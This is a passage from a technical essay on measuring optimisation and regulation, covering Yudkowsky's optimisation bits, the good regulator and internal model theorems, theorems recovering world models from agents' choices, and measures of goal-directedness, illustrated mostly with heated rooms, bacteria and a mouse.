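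The infinite score is a practical problem because no number of successful nights can prove that a regulator always succeeds. A regulator that succeeds on 100 nights out of 100 might have a true success rate of 97%, 99.9% or 100%, and its score would be 1.6 bits, 4.0 bits or infinite, respectively. The swapped version would be between 0.8 and 1 bit for the same rates, so it is much easier to estimate. The loss of the sixth requirement also means that only a distribution over many nights has a score, not a single night.

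### Hard problems and small targets

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that people also achieve unlikely things through wealth and power. Yudkowsky agreed that bits of optimisation are not the same as intelligence. Someone who loses their limbs, for example, becomes less powerful but no less intelligent. *Optimization* defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but Yudkowsky rates it as stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and whole ecosystems to do so.

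The AI researcher Shane Legg objected that the size of a target is a poor measure of how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in an enormous space is trivial to find if a smooth slope leads to it. For example, a program scores 664 bits for setting 100 dials, each with 100 positions, to zero. A much larger target can be almost impossible to find if nothing points towards it. Another commenter later compared subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true. One can choose the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, although the second can be vastly harder.

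Yudkowsky replied that how hard a problem seems depends on who is solving it. Once the chess computer Deep Blue was finished, its programmers could start a game without effort, but the machine still had to steer each game towards a win. Yudkowsky would compare its power with Kasparov's, not with the effort of starting a game. Legg was not persuaded, because very simple programs on modest hardware, which nobody would call powerful minds, would still get huge scores.

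The disagreement is about what the score should measure. A thermostat follows a trivial rule, but it does keep the room within its target temperature range, and a measure of steering should count that. Legg's examples show that the same score can't also measure cleverness.

### Whether costs are already in the score

In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant objected that the measure has no term for time or computing power, so an exhaustive search gets the highest score. Another replied that the score already accounts for both, because it depends on the outcome the system achieves. If an AI has a year to produce something before it is destroyed, and spends that year on an exhaustive search it doesn't finish, it scores zero.

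The first participant then pointed out that exhaustive search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years. Suppose a search draws a million random candidates a second from the default distribution and keeps the best. It scores about 29 bits after ten minutes and 48 after ten years, gaining one bit each time the running time doubles. The second participant accepted this, and said that the score belongs to a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm in the abstract. The first participant had already conceded that the objection had little force as long as someone states the resource limits.

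That seems the right approach for regulators too. A tester has to state the time allowed anyway, and the heater's limit is part of the system under test. But resource use affects the score only if it makes the system fail. Two heaters that keep the temperature within the same band get the same score even if one burns three times as much fuel, so a tester who cares about fuel needs a separate measure of it.

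Dividing the bits by the resources is a poor choice for that figure, as Yudkowsky later acknowledged. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. A blind search needs about 1.1 trillion guesses to find a 40-bit result, so at one guess per operation the first mind has done barely better than random guessing. A blind search for an 80-bit result would need about 10²⁴ guesses, which is about 600 billion times the number of operations the second mind used.

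### Comparing the cost with a random search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, make this comparison the basis of a measure of biological intelligence. Their search efficiency is

K = log₁₀ (τ_blind / τ_agent)

where τ_agent is the average cost for the organism to reach its goal and τ_blind is the average cost for a random walk. The cost can be time or energy. K is zero for a system that does no better than chance, and each additional unit means a tenfold saving. The random walker must have the same possible moves as the organism, with the same constraints and costs.

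Their first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to a patch of nutrients 100 micrometres (ten cell lengths) away. *Dictyostelium* cells that wander at random spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds for a random search. A cell following the signal takes about 100 seconds.

The second example is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride, which destroys its head within three days in about 83% of cases. Over 37 days the worm grows a new head that tolerates barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new head and the original. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing the right ten of these together, which leaves 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations to search. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one new combination every 30 hours.

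| Organism | Blind search | Organism's own time | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoeba | 15,000–20,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.18–2.30 |
| Flatworm | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds | about 21 |

The amoeba's figure is more believable because both times are based on measurements of moving cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula for the random walk would halve the blind time and lower K by 0.3. There is a larger uncertainty because their formula gives roughly the time to wander 100 micrometres in any direction, and finding a patch in one particular place takes longer. On an unbounded surface the average time to find the patch is infinite, so K also depends on the size of the dish.

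The flatworm's figure depends almost entirely on the imagined search, and Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as its model of random search. They call the figure conservative because the worm may have had far more than 2,700 genes to choose from. But they also assume that only one combination works and that getting nine of the ten genes right doesn't help. If one combination in a million worked, K would fall from 21 to 15. If each correct change helped a little and the cells could keep it, they would need only about 2,700 tries for each gene in turn, and 100,000 cells could make that many in a single round. Ten rounds would take 12.5 days, less than the worm's 37, and K would be about −0.5. This search isn't blind, since the cells have to detect which changes help, but it shows that a very simple rule could account for all 21 orders of magnitude.

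K also adds up differently from Yudkowsky's bits. If the amoeba crosses two such gaps one after the other, a blind search and the amoeba's own search both take twice as much effort, so K stays at about 2.2. K grows with the number of parts only when a blind searcher would have to get them all right at once, as with the ten genes. K measures a search that ends on arrival, so it suits an amoeba travelling to food better than a thermostat, which has to stay at its target.

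### Whose probabilities

Every measure in this section except K depends on a default distribution, whose probabilities can describe what an observer knows as well as the world itself. Garrett Baker, in the discussion of mattmacdermott's essay, thought this made the approach suspect. If someone writes a program and knows exactly where it will end up, the result doesn't surprise them, so on a measure based on surprise the program would seem to stop being an optimiser once its author understood it.

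The reply is that the relevant probabilities describe the world without the system. In mattmacdermott's example, a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot scores 11 bits, however well its builder can predict what it will do. Learning more about the room can even raise the score, if it makes the observer surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot. This answers the objection as Baker first put it, but not Demski's separate worry about how to imagine the robot's absence. mattmacdermott proposed the controlled experiment described earlier to address that worry.

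Even with an experiment, the score depends on which cases the tester groups together. On a night with a known push of −0.5 °C per hour, the unregulated room is certain to end 5 degrees too cold, so its chance of ending in the band is zero and the regulator scores infinitely many bits. On a perfectly calm night, the chance is 1 and the score is zero. The figure of 4.3 bits appears only when the tester pools nights with different weather. It need not reflect anyone's ignorance, because the tester can count how often the unregulated room ends in the band, but it depends on the climate as well as the regulator.

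The number of trials also limits how high a score an experiment can support. If none of 1,000 unregulated nights ends in the band, the default chance is probably below about 1 in 330, which supports a minimum score of 8.4 bits but not a higher minimum. Justifying a much higher score requires a model of what happens without the system. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact score for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

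A high score is not necessarily strong evidence that an optimiser is present. Yudkowsky describes the score as the surprise one would feel if there were no optimiser, but a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the evidence also depends on how likely the outcome would be with one. If any optimiser in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

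The ranking can also produce false evidence if the tester chooses it after seeing the outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by subtracting the bits needed to describe what the mind wants, which here number 30 and cancel the gain. If the same sequence came up again the next day, the two results would score 60 bits in total, while the description would still take only 30. Even then, a simpler mechanical explanation would take precedence, as it does for a coin that always lands heads.

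## When countering disturbances requires an internal model

The measures so far score a regulator by its effects, so it could score well whether it contains a model of the disturbances it faces or simply pushes back against them. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that good regulation requires a model. Their proof supports a much weaker conclusion, but later theorems identify kinds of success that do require a model, in several senses of the word.

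### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's set-up has three variables. S is the state of the system to be regulated, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Each state has a fixed probability. A policy gives the probability of each response in each state. An optimal policy minimises the entropy of Z. The theorem is that the simplest optimal policy is a function from S to R, so it has one fixed response to each state.

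The proof supposes that an optimal policy sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the policy chose that one more often, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall, so the policy can't have been optimal. All the responses that an optimal policy uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the policy can drop all but one of them without changing the results.

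Suppose the weather pushes a room's temperature by −1 or +1 °C per hour with equal probability. A heat pump always cancels the warm push, but when the push is cold, it either cancels it or stays off, with equal probability. The net push is then 0 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the pump always cancels the cold push too, the entropy falls to zero.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They conclude that designers of regulators have to make models, and that a brain must model its environment to regulate it efficiently.

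The theorem does not support this. As Conant and Ashby acknowledge, it covers only the simplest optimal regulators. A regulator that picks at random between two equally good responses is also optimal, but the theorem does not apply to it. The function from S to R can be constant. The blind pump described earlier, which always heats by seven degrees, leaves zero entropy, so it meets the definition of a model even though it contains no information about the room. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the state, so a wire that passes the state along could also count as a model.

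Because entropy does not depend on the target, a "good" regulator in this sense can also be useless. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a town whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing gets dirty streets every time, so it counts as better than one that sometimes cleans them, because its outcomes have lower entropy.

### Forcing the model inside

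*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees only some data X about S instead of S itself, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best response then depends on X only through the posterior, which is the probability of each state given the data. The simplest optimal regulator therefore responds in the same way to any two values of X that give the same posterior. It behaves as if it had calculated the posterior, but it need not do so internally.

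The second step puts the posterior inside the regulator by splitting the information in two. The regulator receives X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which sets the task, and it responds using only M and Y. Wentworth proves that M must be the posterior, in some code, under four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions maximise expected utility.
- The information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
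- M holds no more information than the best decisions require.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task calls for different decisions.

Suppose a heating controller reads a barometer in the evening and decides in the morning whether to preheat the house. Preheating is worthwhile above a 30% chance of a cold day if fuel is cheap, and above a 70% chance if it is expensive. The controller learns the price only in the morning.

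| Evening reading | Chance of a cold day | Preheat if fuel is cheap? | Preheat if fuel is expensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No | No |
| B | 10% | No | No |
| C | 50% | Yes | No |
| D | 90% | Yes | Yes |

If fuel were always cheap, the controller would need only two memory states, one for A or B and one for C or D. Because the price can vary, it needs three, one for each different chance of a cold day. It has to store the forecast until the price, which determines how to use the forecast, is available.

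A controller with spare memory could store the reading itself and decide just as well. Its memory, M, would still determine the posterior but would also contain other information. Without the limit on memory, the theorem therefore shows that the posterior can be recovered from M, but not that M contains only the posterior.

Wentworth was unsure whether the first step also works for a regulator that minimises entropy, because the best response to one reading then depends on the responses to others. For example, a heater that brings every mild night to exactly 20 °C and every cold night to exactly 18 °C leaves no entropy on either kind of night, but leaves 1 bit overall if they are equally common. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that the result still holds. The entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies, so choosing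 at random between two responses, or giving different responses to two readings with the same posterior, can't do better than always using the better response. The essay stresses that this result about a regulator's behaviour implies nothing about its internal structure.

### The internal model principle

A commenter on that essay objected that a room thermostat regulates without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't describe thermostats because it leaves out time and feedback. The essay's author recommended the *internal model principle* for systems that run continuously. Francis and Wonham established it in the 1970s for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes.

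In the heated room without walls, a constant push of −1.5 °C per hour leaves the original regulator, u = −x, with a standing error of 1.5 °C. An *integrator* removes this error by adding up the deviation over time. Let v be its output:

u = −x + v

dv/dt = −0.25x

While the room is too cold, v keeps rising. It can settle only when the error is zero, and by then it supplies all the heating.

| Hours since the push began | Error without the integrator (°C) | Error with the integrator (°C) | Integrator's output (°C per hour) |
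|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | −0.91 | 0.14 |
| 2 | −1.30 | −1.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −1.49 | −0.62 | 1.07 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −0.10 | 1.44 |
| 24 | −1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |

Conant and Ashby regarded regulation by error as a primitive method that can only partly succeed, because the regulator acts only after an error has occurred. A cow in an icy wind does better because its skin senses the cold and it produces more heat before its blood cools. Against a constant push, however, error feedback fails only at the start, as the integrator shows.

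The integrator reproduces the form of the disturbance. A constant push obeys dw/dt = 0, and the integrator obeys the same equation, dv/dt = 0, when the error is zero. The designer builds in this equation but not the size of the push, which the integrator determines through feedback.

Perfect regulation needs something like this because the push continues after the error has gone. The sensor reads zero from then on, so the regulator has to keep producing the opposite of the push without any further information about it. Some part of the regulator must therefore be able to generate a signal of that form.

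A push that rises and falls in a smooth daily cycle has a different form, so it needs a different model. It obeys d²w/dt² = −ω²w, where ω is 2π/24 per hour. The matching part is an oscillator with the same frequency:

d²v/dt² = −ω²v − 0.25 dx/dt

With no error, the oscillator keeps swinging once a day. Any error adjusts the size and timing of the swing until the swing cancels the disturbance. For disturbances that reach 1 °C per hour, the table gives the error that remains, or its amplitude if the temperature keeps oscillating.

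| Regulator | Constant push | 24-hour cycle | 12-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| With integrator | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| With 24-hour oscillator | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

Each addition removes the disturbance it matches and does little or nothing for the others. The integrator also isn't enough for a disturbance that keeps growing. If the cold deepens by 0.1 °C per hour every hour, the room stays 0.4 °C too cold until the heater saturates. Removing that error takes a second integrator.

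Chemotaxis, the process by which bacteria move towards or away from chemicals, is a living example. *Design Principles as Minimal Models* describes its integral feedback, which returns the system's output to its previous level after a lasting change in input.

### What the principle assumes

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a version of the principle for any system with a finite number of states, linear or not. It has four conditions:

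- **Internal stability:** from any starting state, the whole system settles into behaviour that depends only on the outside world, meaning whatever generates the disturbances or the changing target.
- **Perfect regulation:** once the system has settled, the error is exactly zero.
- **Error feedback:** while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- **Detectability:** different states of the outside world eventually lead to different states of the controller.

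In the version of Wonham's result that assumes error feedback, the controller contains a faithful copy of the outside world's dynamics. A second version drops that assumption and instead requires regulation to stay perfect when the properties of the outside world, the controller and the controlled system vary over a rich enough range. A controller that meets this requirement must use error feedback and contain an internal model.

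The heated room shows why this robustness matters. The occupants could also remove the standing error by turning up the dial by 1.5 °C. But if the heater then delivers only 80% of what the controller commands, the room with the adjusted dial becomes about 0.4 °C too cold. The integrator instead raises its command to 1.875 °C per hour and returns the room exactly to the target.

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) question two of the principle's assumptions. One is error feedback, which many good regulators violate, because a regulator that only has to stay within a band in a noisy world must keep reacting while it is inside the band. The other is that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They find this hard to justify, and without it they can show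 only that the controller models the environment, the controlled system and itself taken together.

The requirement of zero error also matters, because a regulator can keep the error small without an internal model. The proportional regulator has no model, yet it holds the room within 2 °C against any push of up to 2 °C per hour. If it responded 100 times as sharply, the error of 1.5 °C would fall to 0.015 °C. Wonham notes that a regulator with only error feedback needs high gain of this kind to be precise.

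Whether an integrator counts as a model is also open to dispute. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so loosely that they cover systems without one. For Thobani, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. An integrator meets this standard only weakly. Its output matches the push and implicitly predicts that the push will stay the same, but the regulator can't use it to work out anything else about the weather.

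### A theorem that covers every regulator

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* uses a definition of "model" loose enough to apply to all good regulators. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues start with an agent, an environment and a set of acceptable joint states, and assume that nothing happens at random. The agent is a good regulator if the acceptable set contains a non-empty safe set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves once inside it.

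They prove that this is true exactly when an observer can interpret the agent as having suitable beliefs. The observer assigns to each of the agent's internal states a set of environment states that the agent "believes" possible. These beliefs must always imply that the agent's goal is being met, and they must change consistently as the agent acts and senses, although it may forget details.

A thermostat might switch its heater on when the temperature falls to 19 °C and off when it rises to 22 °C. The temperature rises by one degree per step with the heater on and falls by one with it off. An observer can assign the belief "19, 20 or 21 °C" to the "on" state and "20, 21 or 22 °C" to the "off" state. If the heater is on and the sensor reads 20 °C, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 20 °C. The thermostat stays on, so its assigned belief is still "19, 20 or 21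 °C", which is less precise but consistent with the reading.

This theorem does not assume zero error or simplicity, but it also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its assigned belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue, and expect many living things to fall in between.

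The model also depends on the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set of states to use. Two observers can therefore assign different beliefs to the same thermostat, but only beliefs that the system's actual dynamics make consistent. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, so success alone doesn't show whether a regulator's model is rich or trivial.

### Recovering a model from choices

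In two more recent theorems, an agent's success in many different situations does make this distinction. Both theorems show how to reconstruct facts about the environment from what the agent does.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and knows how its environment has been altered. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If it has zero regret under every alteration in a large class, its decisions reveal the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility, including those it never observes. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions reveal only an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

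The method finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose someone must decide whether to take an umbrella without looking outside, and cares only about matching the weather. An experimenter tells them the day will be forced dry with probability q and left alone otherwise. As q increases, an optimal decision-maker eventually leaves the umbrella at home. The switch happens when rain and dry weather are equally likely, so if it happens at q = 0.375, the natural chance of rain must be 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Altering other variables, such as air pressure, reveals how they affect the rain and each other.

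The theorem has three main conditions. The alterations must include changes to every relevant variable and random mixtures of those changes. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that matter to the agent's utility, which excludes thermostats. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

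Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent to act repeatedly and change its environment, and they vary its goals instead of the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and can reach from any other state, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

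√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The procedure gives the agent either-or goals. For example, if a heater doesn't always light, the tester lets the agent choose between making it light at most k times in 50 attempts and making it light more than k times. If a very capable agent switches to the first option when k reaches 40, the heater lights about 80% of the time. The table gives the largest possible error when P = 0.5.

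| Longest goal (number of subgoals) | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as possible | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 (no information) |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue very long goals at all. But Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent optimal only for immediate goals need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

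They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe.

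Adapting to altered environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables always change together, an agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know this once someone alters one of them.

Both theorems show that an agent's policy contains the same information as a model, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions, and a tester could recover the environment's probabilities from it. Such a table would be far larger than a list of those probabilities, so in practice a compact agent that succeeds this widely probably stores the probabilities more efficiently.

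### Which scores are evidence of a model

The size of the largest disturbance a regulator can counter is not evidence that it has an internal model, because doubling the heater's maximum output can double that size without any change to the controller. High mutual information between the room and the heater isn't enough evidence either. Like the Touchette–Lloyd bound, it shows that information about the room reaches the heater, but a proportional thermostat uses that information immediately and stores none of it.

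Precise compensation is better evidence, if the regulator senses only the error. An error that disappears while the push continues implies that the regulator can generate the opposite of that push itself. But a thermometer that reads to the nearest 0.1 °C can't distinguish zero error from the 0.015 °C left by a very sharp proportional response. A tester can tell a proportional regulator from an integrator by waiting for the room to settle and then feeding the controller a constant reading of zero error. The proportional regulator stops heating, and the room cools by 1.5 °C per hour. The integrator keeps supplying 1.5 °C per hour, so the room stays on target. The tester should repeat this with pushes of different sizes, because a heater permanently set to 1.5 °C per hour would pass the test once.

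Countering a wide range of disturbances is evidence of a richer model only if no single simple rule would counter them all. The proportional regulator copes with every pattern of weather within its limit by applying the same rule. A better test changes the situation so that the old rule fails, and gives the regulator no chance to learn from its mistakes. For example, the tester could tell the regulator that an installer has swapped the heat pump's connections, so that a command to heat now cools the room. A regulator that reverses its commands at once might just have a rule for that fault. If it also responds correctly the first time to many other faults, and to new targets that take several steps to reach, its behaviour must contain a good deal of information about how the room works.

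## What a score says about agency and what it hides

The measures described so far quantify how strongly a system steers. From a high score, one might infer that the system has a goal, or even that it is an agent. Philosophers began to argue about that inference in the 1940s, when homing torpedoes and thermostats made it natural to talk of machines with goals.

### Goals as compensation for disturbances

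Some theories hold that having a goal is just compensating for disturbances. Gerd Sommerhoff gave an early version in *Analytical Biology* (1950), which he called "directive correlation". In a directive correlation, a response and a circumstance that occurs at the same time both depend on an earlier event, and together they produce a later outcome. If the earlier event had been different, within some range, the response and the circumstance would both have changed but together still produced that outcome. A response to one version of the event, paired with the circumstance from another, would not produce it.

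For example, a heating system with an outdoor thermometer might detect an approaching cold front. The heater then warms the room at the same rate as the front would cool it, whether that is 0.5 °C or 1.5 °C per hour, so the room stays at 20 °C. If the heater warmed the room by only 0.5 °C per hour against a loss of 1.5 °C, the room would cool by 1 °C every hour. The heater can match cooling of up to 2 °C per hour, so that is the largest disturbance it can counter.

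Ernest Nagel (1961) calls a system goal-directed if, when a disturbance changes one part in a way that would prevent the outcome, other parts change to make up for it. A torpedo homing on a ship's noise is goal-directed because the ship's movement changes the angle of the sound, which makes other parts turn the rudder. Nagel excludes a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl because it has no separate parts that respond to one another.

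Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reduces this tradition to two conditions. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates when something disturbs it on the way. Neither condition depends on purposes or a designer's intentions. On this view, if a weapon built to hit soldiers were organised so that it pursued civilians, hitting civilians would be its goal.

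The main difficulty is identifying the goal of a system that fails to reach it. If a cat crouches at a mousehole all afternoon and catches nothing, its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as that of catching a mouse. A definition could also consider what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious definitions of this kind either have counterexamples or become empty, and suggests that goal-directedness may be a basic power of certain systems. Testing for a goal is easier than defining one, because a tester can release a mouse on one day and a bird on another and see what the cat does.

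### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two conditions into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the fraction that would do so by chance. Persistence is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is towards the goal. For plasticity, they plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal, using medians, and fit a straight line. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope, so a system that always takes the shortest path scores 1.

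The researchers applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. A camera recorded the bacteria's positions, and every half-second counted as one move. They also tested a person who moved one fingertip along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Over 40 searches, the person first felt the heat at an average of about four grid units from the source.

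| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, over most of the channel | 0.03–0.05 | 0.50 or 0.71, depending on the finish line |
| Person, 1 to 4 units from the source | 0.39–0.48 | 0.18 for the whole search |
| Person, 4 to 12 units from the source | 0.09–0.26 | |

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The person's results support the first conclusion, because persistence was clearly higher where the heat was detectable.

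The evidence that persistence and plasticity are independent is weaker. It rests on one contrast: the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. The paper warns that the two experiments are too different to compare. The person could move only along grid lines, but the starting distance was measured in a straight line, so even a perfect search would have scored 0.71 if the target lay diagonally from the start.

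The bacteria's high plasticity may also come from how the researchers selected the paths. The figure includes only bacteria that reached the finish line while the camera was following them, which favours direct paths. A plasticity of 0.71 means a path 1.4 times as long as the distance covered, with about 86% of it leading towards the goal, yet only about 52% of all the bacteria's moves went that way. If every step on a line had the same length, a persistence of 0.04 would mean a net gain of 4 steps in every 100. The average path would then be 25 times the starting distance, so plasticity calculated from averages would also be 0.04. The two measures can differ when steps vary in length, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

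Neither persistence nor plasticity measures a system's strength. In calm weather, the small and the large heater both move the room steadily towards its set temperature, so both score 1 on each measure. A ball sinking through syrup to the bottom of a bowl also scores 1 on each. Lee and McShea accept this, and say that the scores can't be used to determine whether a system is goal-directed.

### Large effects without steering

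The walls of a house control nothing, but they can increase the largest disturbance the house can tolerate. Powers's check of covering the sensor identifies this passive stability because a wall has no sensor to cover.

Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives two other cases against definitions that compare the world with and without a system. The first, from Abram Demski, is a cap that keeps water in a bottle. If one open bottle in 1,000 would still be full after a day in a rucksack, a reliable cap scores about 10 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Yudkowsky would exclude the cap because "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than "optimiser". Filan is uneasy with this because a real optimiser might also have a simple mechanical description. Freezing the cap's behaviour is a more direct test. A cap that repeats exactly what it did before keeps the water in just as well, so it scores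 zero on Bostock's measure.

The second case is Filan's liver. Without it Filan would die and earn nothing, so it greatly raises Filan's bank balance, but it isn't optimising for that. Freezing the liver's behaviour doesn't reveal this, because a liver that repeated yesterday's behaviour whatever Filan ate would soon do harm. The test for the controlled variable does reveal it, because the liver responds to changes in blood chemistry but not to an emptied bank account.

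A commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on. In a rucksack, it would score the same 10 bits as the ordinary cap, and the difference between them would appear only when somebody tried to unscrew it.

### Strength mistaken for skill

A bigger heater can raise the largest tolerable disturbance without any improvement in the control law. A tester can remove this effect by dividing the result by the largest disturbance that the best possible law could counter with the same heater. In the room without walls, with the sharper control law (k = 2) and an allowed deviation of 2 °C, this ratio is 100% whether the heater's limit is 2 or 4 °C per hour.

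The opposite mistake is to overlook a skilled system that has weak actuators. The table shows how long each regulator keeps the room within 1 °C of the target when a storm cools it by 1.5 °C per hour. The second regulator has a weather forecast, so it warms the room by a degree before the storm and then runs at full power.

| Regulator | Time within the band |
|---|---|
| Small heater, original law (k = 1) | 57 minutes |
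| Small heater with a forecast | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Large heater, original law (k = 1) | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| Large heater, sharper law (k = 2) | no limit |

The second regulator can withstand a steady push of only 0.6 °C per hour, while the third can withstand 1 °C per hour. Ranking them by the largest steady push they can tolerate therefore puts them in the wrong order for this storm. Empowerment also favours the larger heater. To isolate skill, a tester should give every regulator the same heater. With equal heaters, the forecast makes the regulator last 2.3 times as long.

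### Capacity that doesn't show

Some systems score low because they prevent disturbances. If someone shuts the window before the wind rises, the draught cools the room by 0.2 °C per hour instead of 1.5, and the heater has almost no heat loss to offset. Any measure of exercised power then misses most of the control. The tester can correct this by counting the person as part of the regulator and measuring the wind outside, or by locking the window open to see what the heater can do alone. If a system has never been disturbed, the tester has to apply increasingly large disturbances until it fails.

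A system that changes its goal can look as if it has broken. If a thermostat's owner turns it down from 20 to 16 °C for the night, every measure based on distance from 20 °C gets worse. A small disturbance to the room's temperature distinguishes a changed goal from a failure, because a thermostat working at its new setting will counteract it and a failed heater won't. Anyone who attributes a bad result to a change of goal should have to predict how the system will respond to the next disturbance, because otherwise any failure could be explained that way.

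A score can be misleading about an agent's goals when the agent has false beliefs. In the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a commenter describes Alice, who loves paintings and has lived her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every reason to think that pressing the button creates paintings, but it destroys them. Measured by results, she is very effective at destroying paintings. To test whether that is her goal, one could tell her the truth and see whether she stops.

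### Would the system adapt?

The agent-foundations researcher Alex Altair and the research group Dovetail respond to these cases by accepting simple attractors, such as the ball in the bowl, as weak optimisers and reserving the word "agent" for a richer class of systems. This keeps the scores unchanged but requires a separate account of what agents are. The alternative is to add a stricter requirement to the test.

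*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the flow as well as a valve would, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change either figure over many trials, so the mouse has a chance to learn about the change.

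| Mouse moves as intended | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese should head right in the first and last rows and left in the other two. If it changes direction this way, it is adapting to the effects of its own actions. Changing both figures at once, as in the last row, leaves the best direction the same, so an experiment that made only that change could miss the agent.

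A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same in every square, the mouse has no reason to care where it ends up and should stop adapting to the ice. That would show that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Repeating such experiments on every variable identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals.

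Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer under several assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, which no real animal does. Under weaker assumptions, the method still identifies every real decision but may also identify some that don't exist.

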